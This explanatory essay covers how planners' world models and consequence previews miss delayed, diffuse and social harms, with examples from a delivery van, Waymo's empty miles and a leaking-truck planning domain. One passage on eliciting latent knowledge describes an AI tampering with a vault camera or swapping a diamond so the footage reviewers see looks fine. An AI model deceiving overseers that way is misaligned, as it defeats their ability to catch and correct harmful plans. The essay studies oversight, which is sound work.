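# Delayed, Diffuse and Social Harms That a Planner's World Model Leaves Out

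## What a consequence preview shows and how a harm can be missing from it

A consequence preview is a forecast of what a plan will lead to, which an AI system shows to a person or a checking program before it carries the plan out. The forecast may be a series of images, a table of numbers or a paragraph of text. It comes from a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. Robots, driving systems and software agents (programs that operate a computer on someone's behalf) can all plan with world models. Previews are appealing for safety because a reviewer who sees the result of a bad plan in advance can stop the plan.

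This arrangement works well for collisions and broken objects, because they happen soon, in one place, to things a camera can record. Many other harms are delayed, diffuse or socially mediated. Delayed harms appear only after the forecast has ended, diffuse harms are tiny for each person but large in total, and socially mediated harms come about through the responses of people, markets or institutions. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) gives the example of software that sets rents. Each price may look insignificant on its own, yet by 2022 there was evidence that one such algorithm might have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. Whether a preview could have shown that harm depends on how planning with a world model works.

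### From a situation to a preview

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as one that captures how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions. Given an action a and a state s, which is the model's description of the situation at one moment, the model f predicts the next state, s′ = f(s, a).

The state is a list of quantities called state variables. In some systems each variable has a plain meaning, such as the speed of a car. In many recent systems, a neural network called an encoder compresses camera images into a "latent" state whose individual numbers mean nothing to a human reader. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) uses latent states of 192 numbers.

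The planner is a separate component that uses the model to choose actions. It encodes the present situation as s and gives the model s and the first action in a candidate sequence. The model returns a predicted next state, s′, which the planner feeds back in with the second action, and this repeats for H steps. H is called the horizon, and the sequence of predicted states is called a rollout. The planner scores each candidate's rollout and picks the best candidate. A standard search method that Bansal and colleagues use for comparison tries 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, five steps deep, so one decision takes 45,000 predictions. Usually the machine executes only the first action or the first few, then observes the new situation and replans, as *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes for a planner that steers towards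 a picture of the goal.

In planners of this type, the score is the distance between the last predicted state and the encoded goal picture, and *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) states that nothing else affects the ranking. A plan that ruins something on the way to the goal can therefore score as well as one that ruins nothing, as long as the damage barely changes the final state. This is a good reason to have a preview, since a reviewer can care about things the score leaves out.

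Getting from a rollout to something a reviewer can read takes one more step. If the variables have plain meanings, the system can print or plot them. If a language model makes the forecast, the rollout is already text. Latent states are harder. Bansal and colleagues describe their planner's objective as "a distance between vectors no one can look at", and they train a decoder, a second network that turns latent states back into pictures. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does the same for a robot arm. The planner itself has no use for the pictures, and the one in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) skips them to save computation. (Some simulators generate realistic scenes as their main product, Waymo's for its robotaxis among them.)

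The images often come from an add-on decoder that introduces errors of its own. Bansal and colleagues separate these from the world model's errors by encoding and decoding a real frame. Any difference from the original comes from the decoder, and the remaining gap between the predicted image and the real one comes from the world model. On one of their tasks, pushing a T-shaped block around a table, the decoded images were so blurry that they advise using them to see where objects are and ignoring fine texture.

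### A van in a bus lane

In an invented case, a driverless delivery van plans to stop in a bus lane for 60 seconds while a customer collects a parcel. Its world model tracks the positions and speeds of everything on the road, and its preview covers the next 10 seconds. The preview shows the van braking smoothly without a collision, and the reviewer approves the plan.

A bus then pulls up behind the van and waits. Its forty riders each lose a minute. If 500 vehicles cause the same delay each day, riders lose 20,000 minutes a day, or about 333 person-hours. Some of them stop taking the bus, and the bus agency later cuts the route. The riders are third parties, people who neither use nor operate the delivery system.

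Every frame of that preview may have been accurate, but the harm was missing from it because of four separate gaps. Closing one does not close the others.

**No variable.** The model contains no riders. It has a moving box with a position and a speed, and a full bus and an empty one get the same description, so lost time cannot appear in a rollout of any length. Designers have ordinary reasons for building models this way. Planning often benefits from compact states that drop unnecessary detail, as *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) notes. One training method that Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey in *Agentic World Modeling* has the encoder learn to work out which action the agent took between two states, and this filters out drifting clouds and flickering backgrounds. For the van, a rider's lost minute is much like a cloud, since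 it changes nothing about where the van can go next. (A model that learns only to predict reward can discard still more.)

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise define a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes but the goal did not prescribe. They point out that if the model lacks the vocabulary to describe a side effect, a person cannot directly make avoiding it part of the goal, even if they foresaw it.

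**Too short a horizon.** Even if the model included riders and a running total of their delay, the preview would still stop after 10 seconds, before most of the wait and months before the route cut. Short horizons are normal. The planners in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* typically look 5 to 25 steps ahead. Errors build up over longer horizons because each prediction becomes the input to the next. In Bansal and colleagues' block-pushing example, the gap between predicted and actual latent states grew from 0.009 to 0.074 over five blocks of actions.

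A controller can still succeed despite this. In another example, an agent has to get through a doorway between two rooms. The rollout showed it stuck against the dividing wall, while the real agent went through the door and reached its target. Late errors in a rollout matter little when the planner replans often, because it soon discards those steps. A reviewer who has to approve the whole plan at the start gets no such correction and has to rely on those late frames. Good task performance is therefore weak evidence that the end of a preview is accurate.

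A preview of one plan can miss a harm that many plans cause together. Suppose the horizon now covers the full wait. The preview shows forty people delayed by a minute, and a sensible reviewer might well let the van stop. The same reviewer, or 500 like them, will let every other van stop too, and the 333 hours are the total delay from all those stops. Perhaps no single stop even changes the agency's decision, in which case a perfect preview of one stop would correctly show no route cut. The company would need to preview a rule, such as "use the bus lane when no legal space is free", applied across the whole fleet. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* makes the general point that even systems taking low-stakes decisions can cause harms that are destructive in aggregate, long-lasting and hard to fix.

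A preview can miss a harm because its model leaves out how people respond. If that fleet-wide rule is run for a year in a model that holds ridership and the timetable constant, the model predicts 333 lost hours every day and a route that is still running at the end of the year. In the example, however, riders leave and the agency reacts. Chu and colleagues call social change "reflexive", meaning that what people believe about a situation alters it. Riders who expect a late bus stop taking it, which weakens the case for the service.

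In a model with a fixed timetable, the route cut cannot happen. Klassen and colleagues list this kind of error separately from missing vocabulary, because a person who trusts such a model has no reason to guard against the effect. Unmodeled responses can also reduce the harm. The agency might put up cameras and fine the vans, which would make the forecast of 333 hours a day too high.

### When the model predicts the harm and the review still fails

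After all these repairs, a fifth failure remains, in which the model predicts the harm but the reviewer either never sees the prediction or does not recognise it as a harm. For example, the company's model might compute the riders' delay correctly while its screen shows only the van's path and a collision warning.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment about a harm that the model represents but the preview doesn't show. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It searches over sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow, and people judge each sequence by the camera footage that the model predicts. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their predicted footage looks fine. To predict that footage accurately, the model must have represented the tampering in some form, but the people judging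 see only the footage.

One remedy is to train an add-on to answer questions about what is really going on, using cases simple enough for people to label, but two kinds of add-on would fit those labels equally well. One reports what the model has represented, and the other reports what a person would conclude from watching the footage. Their answers differ only in the hard cases, where the person would be wrong. The delivery company's problem is easier as long as rider delay is a named variable, because someone only has to put it on the screen. If the delay is encoded in a latent state, someone has to find it there before it can be shown.

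A system can also see an effect without recognising it as bad. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a robot that can observe the scratch it made on a wall but has no information that scratches are undesirable. A checking program can have the same problem. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, distinguishes seeing the evidence, recognising the harm and acting on that recognition. In one set of tests, the page with the relevant fact about a person had loaded before the decision in every run of a DeepSeek model. Even so, 39 to 87 percent of runs ended in the harmful confirmation, depending on where the fact appeared. These agents were carrying out a task rather than reviewing one, but a reviewer built on a similar model could fail in the same way.

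Human reviewers do poorly when they see only the steps of a plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people work with agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights, and suggests that plausible-looking plans misled people into trusting agents that were wrong. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) asked 126 people which of two plans would better help them answer a question. They preferred the more helpful plan less than 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. If anything, both results favour previews, because the participants read steps and had to imagine the outcomes.

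Stating the outcome seems to help, though how much is unclear. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied actions that an agent proposed. They approved 55 percent of the unsafe actions when shown a short description of the action, 32.5 percent when shown a log of events in time order, and 24.2 percent when the display also spelled out the combined consequence. The last improvement is uncertain because the adjusted estimate is compatible with no effect. Better displays can also mislead people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a small study of 12 people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

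In all four studies, people checked an agent's work against a question or instruction in front of them. A reviewer has much less to check against when the harm is a minute lost by strangers on a bus.

### Three tests

"Can a preview represent this harm in principle?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

1. **Can the model express the harm?** Imagine two futures that differ only in whether the harm happened. If the model describes both with the same states, no rollout can tell them apart. The test covers actions as well as states: a model that accepts only one van's manoeuvre as input cannot express the effect of a fleet's rule.
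2. **Can the model predict it?** The forecast has to differ, by roughly the right amount and at the right time, between taking the action and not taking it. The van's model can learn braking from every stop the fleet makes. Route cuts are rare and have many causes, so there is far less to learn from.
3. **Can the reviewer recognise and weigh it?** The reviewer has to see the harm in the preview, understand that it is one, and give it a sensible importance next to the parcel.

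The first question is usually the easiest to answer with a yes, because a designer can nearly always add a variable, so a yes "in principle" is worth little by itself. The third requires a judgement that no forecast can supply. Two reviewers who agree on every number in the preview may still disagree about the van, because one thinks 20,000 lost minutes are as bad as 333 lost hours and the other thinks losing a minute doesn't really harm anyone.

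A failure on the first two tests does not always lead to the harm. Klassen and colleagues point out that a user choosing among several plans may know about effects the model cannot represent, and avoid plans that cause them. For example, someone who rides that bus can see the problem with a van in its lane without a forecast. But this takes human effort that is not always available, and it works only if the reviewer happens to know the street.

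## Robotaxis: simulated street scenes and empty miles

The invented van's problem also arises with real robotaxis, which are taxis that drive themselves. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, has described a very detailed world model of what its cars may meet on the road. It must also tell a California regulator how far those cars drive with and without passengers. The model does not include the main quantity in those filings.

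### What the Waymo World Model generates

The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, generates the sensor readings a car would receive while driving through a scene. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large collection of videos and produces interactive 3D environments. Further training taught it to produce lidar data (3D point clouds measured with laser pulses) as well as camera images. The video training lets the model produce events that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. The company's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant.

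Engineers can steer a simulation with driving actions, scene layout or written prompts. The layout covers the roads, the traffic signals and what other road users do, while a prompt can change the weather or the time of day, or create a whole scene. Because the simulation responds to driving actions, it is a world model in the sense of s′ = f(s, a). Engineers can therefore take a recorded drive in which the car yielded and ask whether it could safely have gone ahead.

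Waymo says that longer simulations are harder to compute and keep stable, and that a more efficient variant of the model can now run longer scenes with far less computation. It doesn't say how many seconds these scenes last. Its examples of long rollouts are single manoeuvres and short drives, such as getting round a stopped car on a freeway or climbing a steep street past motorcyclists.

All of this is for training and testing the driving software, and nobody uses the model to approve a trip before the car sets off. The screen in a robotaxi's cabin is closer to a consequence preview, since it shows the passenger nearby road users and the car's planned path, but only for a short stretch of road ahead. Published driving world models mostly generate clips that last seconds, and the longest clips last minutes.

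A longer clip would do little to reveal this harm. Even if the model could follow one car for a whole day without losing quality, the simulated street would look the same during the several hours when the car had no passenger, because the cameras and lidar point outwards. The rollout would also show other cars waiting at lights, but not how long they would have waited if this car had stayed in its depot. An engineer can use the what-if controls to change how the robotaxi drives through a scene, but assessing this harm requires comparing the same city with and without the fleet.

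### Forty million empty miles

A robotaxi drives empty on its way to the next passenger, and it may also drive around empty while it waits for a request. Transport researchers call this deadheading. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) measured it from the reports that Waymo files with the California Public Utilities Commission. The public versions are heavily redacted, but they include monthly totals of trips, passengers and miles. They also separate the miles driven while repositioning or waiting for a request, the miles to a confirmed pick-up, and the miles with a passenger. Abdelhalim counts the first two as deadheading.

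From August 2023 to December 2025, Waymo's cars completed 13.8 million trips in California and drove 86.3 million miles. They had a passenger for 53.6 percent of those miles, which leaves about 40 million empty ones.

The service became more efficient. The share of miles with a passenger rose from 36 percent in the first month to between 55 and 57 percent by mid-2025, and has stayed there since. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 in the first month to about 2.8 at the end of 2025. The share of miles spent driving to pick-ups slowly declined, which Abdelhalim thinks is likely due to a larger fleet and more riders. The share driven while waiting for a request went up and down with no clear trend. Trips grew by about 15 percent a month on average, so total empty miles kept rising despite the drop per trip.

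The improvement reversed in newer filings. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that 47.9 percent of Waymo's California miles had no rider in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Rides fell by 3 percent while total miles rose by 18 percent, to 33.3 million. By these figures, empty miles per ride rose from roughly 2.8 to 3.9. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, cars may have been repositioning for new service areas, or a pause in freeway driving may have left them badly distributed. Hubbard notes that the data cannot show which of these explains the increase. One quarter does not establish a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that the empty share only falls as a service matures.

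Human drivers deadhead too. *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* (Young, Allen and Wang, 2026) estimates that about a third of the distance ride-hail cars drove in Toronto in 2025 was empty, and Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate of over 40 percent for conventional ride-hailing. Robotaxis therefore look somewhat worse than human-driven services or about the same, depending on the city and the quarter. David Zipper, a contributing writer at Bloomberg, told Streetsblog SF (2026) that industry insiders had promised that robotaxis would deadhead very little.

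### From empty miles to traffic

Abdelhalim's study measures empty driving, not congestion. The traffic a robotaxi trip adds depends on what the passenger would have done otherwise. The figures for the end of 2025 imply a typical trip of about 3.5 miles with a passenger and 2.8 without, or 6.3 in all. The table compares that trip with alternatives, using Toronto's share of empty miles for the human-driven ride.

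| What the robotaxi trip replaces | Miles driven otherwise | Miles added |
|---|---|---|
| A human-driven ride-hail trip, one third of it empty | 5.25 | 1.05 |
| A trip in the passenger's own car | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| A walk, a ride on a bus that runs anyway, or no trip | 0 | 6.3 |

The same trip, with the same 2.8 empty miles, can therefore add six times as much driving depending on what the passenger would have done instead, which the regulator's data do not include. The delay to others also depends on time and place, since an empty mile may delay nobody at 4 a.m. but slightly delay hundreds of people on a crowded street at 5:30 p.m.

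### What researchers expect to happen to traffic

The broadest evidence comes from a 2026 review in *Travel Behaviour and Society* by Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly, engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*, the review combined 195 estimates from 26 articles, which on average put the increase in miles travelled at 5.95 percent. UT Arlington's *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (2026) gives separate averages of about 5.3 percent for shared vehicles and 6.9 percent for non-shared ones. The reasons include empty trips and changes in behaviour. A long commute is less of a burden if nobody has to drive, so people may move farther out. Streetsblog USA's *AVs Will Super-Charge VMT* (2026) adds that travellers could leave public transport for cheap robotaxis, which could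 bankrupt transit agencies.

Nordqvist points out that none of this has been measured in today's fleets. Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, goes further and argues that the studies under review inflate the result. Most are simulations, and many assume that automation makes travel cheaper or less unpleasant, which leads simulated people to travel more. Few use the observed behaviour of robotaxi riders. Riggs would rather start from operating data, and cites the fall in Waymo's share of empty miles from about 63 to 44 percent since 2023.

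The criticism of the method is fair, since a model that assumes easier travel will usually predict more travel. But the assumption may still be true. The falling share of empty miles doesn't test it, because a fleet could become very efficient at serving trips that people would otherwise have made by bus. Data from the third quarter of 2026, after Riggs's paper, also weaken the efficiency trend.

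Southern Methodist University's *Autonomous vehicles could potentially cut DFW congestion* describes 25 experiments with the model that planners use for 13 counties around Dallas and Fort Worth. The experiments set the share of driverless cars at 25, 50 or 100 percent and compared each result with a 2045 scenario without any. With full adoption, delay fell by 33 percent, because smoother driving reduces the stop-and-go traffic that wastes road capacity. Total hours on the road still fell by at least 19 percent when households and jobs moved outwards.

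This result and the review's can both be right, because one concerns delay and the other distance. Delay could fall even with six percent more driving if every car used the road better. But the SMU benefit is largest when all cars are driverless, and a few thousand robotaxis among human drivers can't smooth a whole region's traffic. Robotaxis can drive empty from the first day, so the extra driving may well come long before most of the benefits.

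Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* compares Waymo in California with Uber and Lyft in New York. It summarizes a July 2026 report that the advocacy group produced with Hunter College. Waymo drives 1.71 total miles for each passenger mile, while the New York services drive 1.49. Replacing Uber and Lyft with Waymo would therefore mean 14.8 percent more driving for the same trips. Streetsblog NYC (2026), which shares a parent company with Open Plans, reports that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 miles of driving a day if they joined the existing cars and replaced no trips.

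In California the cars spend an estimated 58 percent of their waiting time parked. That would be difficult in New York, and less parking would make the forecast worse. Open Plans estimates that each percentage point of lost parking time raises deadheading by 1.5 percent, so a fall from 58 to 33 percent would raise it by about 37 percent.

In Waymo's fullest answer, published in *Waymo Speaks* in August, Fleisher (2026), the company's policy development and research manager, objects that New York is much denser than California, so cars there would travel less far between passengers. This is a good objection to the 14.8 percent figure, which reflects differences between places as well as between services. Fleisher puts the empty share at roughly 40 percent for both ride-hailing and driverless fleets. If that is right, a comparison within one city might show little difference. But density also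 makes parking scarce, which increases empty driving. Both sides agree that much depends on whether idle cars can find somewhere to stop.

Fleisher also argues that Waymo has every reason to cut empty miles because it bears the energy, wear and risk of each one, while Uber and Lyft leave these to their drivers. Waymo does have that incentive, but it covers only the company's own costs, not the time lost by people in the cars and buses behind, which no operator pays for. Despite this incentive, miles with no ride assigned rose by 50 percent in the third quarter of 2026, though some of those miles may have been a sensible investment in new territory.

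### A model that contains the fleet

Empty miles are easy to represent in a model whose state describes a fleet. According to Autofleet, researchers at UC Irvine, UC Berkeley and Ajou University used its software to simulate 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. They wanted to test what would happen if the city banned the cars from waiting at the curb between rides. They combined data on ride-hailing demand with forecasts of free curb space, then varied where and when cars could wait and whether the fleet moved them towards expected demand. They measured total distance, customers' waiting times, the share of requests that found a car, and how productively the fleet used the curb.

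A full parking ban raised the fleet's daily distance by nearly 60 percent, or more than 200,000 kilometres. A ban limited to residential areas and metered spaces raised empty travel by 5.4 percent. These results are close to an ideal preview of a rule, since an official can compare the two policies before choosing either.

Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, told Hubbard (2026), in *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*, that when a simulated car has no passenger and nowhere to stop, the software gives it short invented trips around areas of expected demand. Part of the 60 percent therefore reflects a choice about what idle cars do, and a real operator might choose differently. This matters because the choice affects the size of the result, which Hyland said was the only interesting part, since the direction was obvious in advance.

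Waymo approached the researchers and helped design the experiments, though Hyland says the researchers made the final choices and reran nothing at the company's request. Autofleet says Waymo supplied data, but Hyland says it did not. A more important limit is that the study estimates only how much driving a ban would add for a fleet that is already there. Chris Kucera's Streetsblog op-ed, *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026), calls the ban a strange comparison because San Francisco already lets the cars wait at the curb. To learn how much driving the fleet itself adds, a city would need a comparison with no robotaxis and a model of how those 68,000 trips would otherwise happen.

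The simulation takes trips as an input, so it lacks such a model. It also leaves out the harm: "We don't model congestion in our study," Hyland told Hubbard. A regional travel model such as the one in Dallas covers traffic and where people live, but at a much coarser scale.

| | Waymo World Model | San Francisco fleet simulation | Dallas–Fort Worth travel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Roads, signals, weather and road users near one car | 1,700 cars, trip requests and curb space | Travel across 13 counties, with population and jobs |
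| What a user can change | Driving actions, scene layout, written prompts | Curb rules and how the fleet repositions cars | Share of driverless cars, links to signals, where people live |
| Time covered | One manoeuvre or a short drive | Days of service | Conditions in 2045 |
| Who can use the result | Engineers testing driving software | City officials and fleet operators | Regional planners |

A full forecast would join several of these parts. A model of travel choices would predict which trips move to robotaxis, a fleet simulation would turn those trips into empty and occupied miles, and a traffic model would turn the miles into delay. The delay would have to feed back into the travel choices, since people avoid slow roads. Each part exists in some form, so a model can express this harm. It is much less certain that a model can predict it well, because errors in the first part pass through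 all the others and the best evidence on what robotaxis replace is still thin.

Changing the model also changes who should review its forecasts. A passenger can't act on a forecast of citywide delay, but a body that sets fleet sizes or curb rules can. In California, San Francisco manages its own curbs, while the state's motor vehicle department and utilities commission decide how many robotaxis may operate, where and at what hours, as Kucera complains in the Streetsblog SF op-ed. Even if the city commissioned a perfect forecast of a larger fleet's effects, it would have no power to reject the fleet.

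### One trip's share

Perhaps the passenger's screen could still show the harm if someone divided it among rides. Waymo could already show a simple average, such as "This 3.5-mile ride comes with 2.8 miles of empty driving." It could also add an estimate of the delay to other people. If, for illustration, each empty mile delayed 1,000 people by a tenth of a second each, the ride would delay them by 280 seconds in total, a little under five minutes, and no individual could notice the loss.

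A passenger who saw "five minutes of other people's time" would probably take the ride anyway, and that might be the right decision. If the harms simply add up, and each ride is worth more than all the harm it causes, then the rides together are worth it too. The danger in this case is that a reviewer will round each tenth of a second down to zero, as one might with the bus riders' lost minutes.

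Congestion is less simple because total delay isn't proportional to the number of cars. Traffic engineers often use a formula in which the delay per car grows with the fourth power of traffic volume. If N cars use a road and each loses kN⁴ seconds, where k is a constant for that road, the total loss is kN⁵. One more car then adds about 5kN⁴ seconds. One fifth of this is the added car's own delay, and four fifths is extra delay for the other cars.

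Under this formula, a trip has no single "share" of the delay. If every car's screen showed the delay that car adds, the screens would sum to five times the actual total. Screens that divided the total equally would sum correctly, but each would show only a fifth of the delay that removing that car would save. A trip's share also depends on how many other cars the forecast includes. Doubling the traffic multiplies each car's delay by sixteen, so a preview that adds one robotaxi to today's streets can look harmless, and so can the next thousand previews if each starts from the same streets. Each forecast may be accurate for its own trip, but together they would miss most of the harm because none includes the other added robotaxis.

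As with the van and the bus route, almost no single robotaxi trip determines whether a transit agency cuts a service. A preview could show a small probability of a large loss, but only if its model included how close the agency already was to a cut.

An average can also overstate the empty miles that one ride adds. Refusing a ride doesn't take a car off the street once the operator has put it there. If the car can't park, it may circle until the next request, so accepting a passenger could reduce its empty miles that hour. In the third quarter of 2026, rides fell while empty miles rose, which is hard to explain if empty miles follow only from passengers' choices. They depend heavily on how many cars the company runs, where it sends them to wait and where the city lets them stop. A warning on the passenger's screen would therefore reach someone who has very little control over the harm.

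Regulators have tried to act on the fleet directly. In 2019, New York's taxi commission adopted a cap on the share of time that ride-hail cars could spend without a passenger in congested parts of Manhattan, but litigation delayed it. A later New York City Council report proposed charging for the empty time instead. A charge has an advantage over any display because the operator's dispatch software would count the harm as a cost whenever it decided where to send a car, without anyone having to read a preview of each trip. To set the amount, though, the city needs a forecast of the whole fleet's effect on traffic.

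## Two small planning problems: a leaking truck and an open door

A charge on empty driving covers one known harm. Planning researchers have tried to make software avoid side effects in general, so that nobody has to foresee each one and set a charge for it. They usually start with small invented worlds where they can work out every consequence exactly. A world with a leaking truck shows how a planner can miss harm to third parties, and a story about an open door shows how it can mishandle delayed effects.

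### Oil in the beaver's way

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid called the Canadian wildlife domain. A robot truck has to reach a factory. It leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route to the factory puts all three places out of the animals' reach. The truck can clean up to three squares, so better plans exist, but nothing in the goal "be at the factory" makes the planner look for them.

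The model is written in STRIPS, a standard planning notation. A state lists the facts that are true, and any fact not listed is false. These facts are called fluents because they can change. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand, facts it adds and facts it deletes. For example, driving onto a square adds the fact that the square is oily.

Klassen and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among the plans that reach the factory:

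- **Change as little as possible.** The planner counts the facts that differ from the start, apart from those the goal asked for, and looks for the lowest count.
- **Keep others' goals reachable.** The planner receives a list of goals that each animal might have, and minimises how many become unreachable. Weights can make some goals matter more than others.
- **Keep others' policies working.** A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. The planner minimises how many of the animals' policies stop leading to their goals. This is stricter, because an animal that could still get there by a new path counts as harmed if its old path fails.

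The planner checks the goals by simulating the animals. Once the truck has arrived, it saves a copy of the state, lets one animal try for one goal, restores the copy and moves on to the next goal. Each failure adds to the cost of the truck's plan, so ordinary cost-minimising software can choose the plan.

| Objective | Facts changed | Goals blocked (of 3) | Policies broken (of 3) | Planning time |
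|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the factory | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Change as little as possible | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Keep goals reachable | not reported | 1 | not reported | 38.0 s |
| Keep policies working | not reported | not reported | 1 | 6.5 s |

Minimising change didn't help the animals at all. The count treats oil on a square that nobody uses the same as oil on the beaver's path. (In two other test domains, the plan with the fewest changes did happen to leave every goal reachable.)

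All three objectives depend on the fluent for oil. Without it, driving to the factory changes nothing except the truck's position, so the direct route looks almost free of side effects. The simulated animals walk straight across the truck's path, and every goal and policy passes the check. The two objectives that protect the animals also require the model to contain the animals, their possible goals and the rule that oil stops them.

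It also matters whose abilities the planner protects. Several earlier methods preserve only the agent's own ability to do things later. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still reach it, but shorter people can't.

Even with the right fluents, these objectives would miss the harm to the bus riders. Each delayed rider can still reach the same stop on the same bus, so no goal becomes unreachable and no policy fails. The paper mentions a variant that would also count a goal as harmed if it became harder to achieve, which could capture a lost minute. The check is also limited, as the paper acknowledges, to what one animal could do immediately after the truck stops, so it ignores longer sequences of goals.

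### A richer vocabulary and a vaguer goal

People wrote the oil fluents by hand. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen and colleagues ask what changes when a system instead learns its model from data.

But learned models may widen the gap between what people ask for and what a plan does. Someone who builds a model by hand has to think about oil and vases, and usually writes the goal at the same time. Someone who only writes goals for a learned model may not know which fluents it contains, or may misread one, for instance by misjudging how little an object must be to count as "small". Untrained users may expect the planner to fill in common sense, as another person would.

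A general-purpose model may have a very large vocabulary, with fluents for things nobody thought to mention in the goal. Software could use these to detect unrequested changes before the plan runs, and either avoid them or ask a person about them.

Both sides are plausible, but the good one rests on a condition that the paper states openly: the learning method has to find fluents for side effects as well as for goals. The paper has no learned model that does this, and its example is the handwritten wildlife domain. Asking people which features a plan may change doesn't remove the condition, since the planner can only ask about features it has. (Language-model world models, which can describe a forecast in any words, loosen this limit.)

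A large vocabulary also makes planning slower. In a warehouse problem from *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects by adding irrelevant duplicates. The time to prepare the problem and find a goal-preserving plan rose from about 17 to 102 seconds, while ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds. Some of the extra time comes from a simple implementation that they think others could improve.

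### What a model trained on reward can leave out

Whether a learned model has anything like a fluent for oil depends partly on its training objective. The clearest case is MuZero, a game-playing system introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019). MuZero turns recent observations into a hidden state. Given that state and a possible action, it predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. It also uses each hidden state to predict the value (the total reward still to come) and the policy (the moves a search would favour).

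Training compares these predictions of reward, value and policy, for five steps ahead, with what happened or what the search found. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real state or contain enough information to redraw the screen. MuZero still equalled AlphaZero, which had been given the rules, at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. This freedom is an advantage for winning games because the model has less to keep track of.

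Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it works. Take a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number. One step of planning computes

T(s) = expected value of [r + γ·v(s′)]

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if this calculation gives the same answer in both for every combination. Any other difference between the models is irrelevant to planning with those policies and functions.

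The truck needs only two states to show what this permits. Suppose it has just driven up to the factory gate. In state C the square behind it is clean, and in state O that square is oily. The next move earns a reward of 10 in both, so v(C) = v(O) = 10. In reality the drive to the gate leads to O. One model predicts this correctly, and another wrongly predicts C. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the drive itself, planning gives:

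- correct model: 0 + 0.9 × v(O) = 9
- wrong model: 0 + 0.9 × v(C) = 9

The two models are value equivalent for the truck. A learned model could even give C and O the same hidden state and still have zero training error, because the reward, the value and the best action are identical in both. No decoder could then recover information about the oil from that hidden state.

We can add a second function u for the beaver, with u(C) = 1 because it can reach the tree and u(O) = 0 because it can't. The correct model gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the wrong one gives 0.9, so the two are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models qualify as equivalent, until only a perfect one remains. This suggests training the model to predict what matters to others as well, but someone must first identify who those others are.

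A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), shows that a model can predict anything about a part of the state that has no effect on value, and planning with it can still produce the best possible policy for the real task. So the fact that a truck always reaches the factory efficiently is no evidence that its model is right about oil. The paper also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training can be understood as a search for such a model.

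These results show what training allows a model to leave out, but a real model may keep more than it has to. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured what models kept in an artificial world with four slowly changing quantities and a distracting pattern on the screen. The models had the same general design as DreamerV3, which learns partly by reconstructing its observations. When the extra training target was a single value, the four quantities were mostly missing from the latent state (R² = 0.10, where 1 is perfect recovery). With all four as targets, R² rose to 0.77. The number of quantities in the state exactly matched the number of independent targets, from one to four. Because these models also learned to reconstruct the screen, this was not a pure test of MuZero's method.

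Reconstruction helps a model keep information about things that are easy to see. In another of Vakalis's environments, every frame plainly showed the four quantities, and models trained only to reconstruct kept all of them. A truck model trained this way would probably keep a large oil slick, but the experiment with the distracting pattern suggests it might lose a faint one against a busy background.

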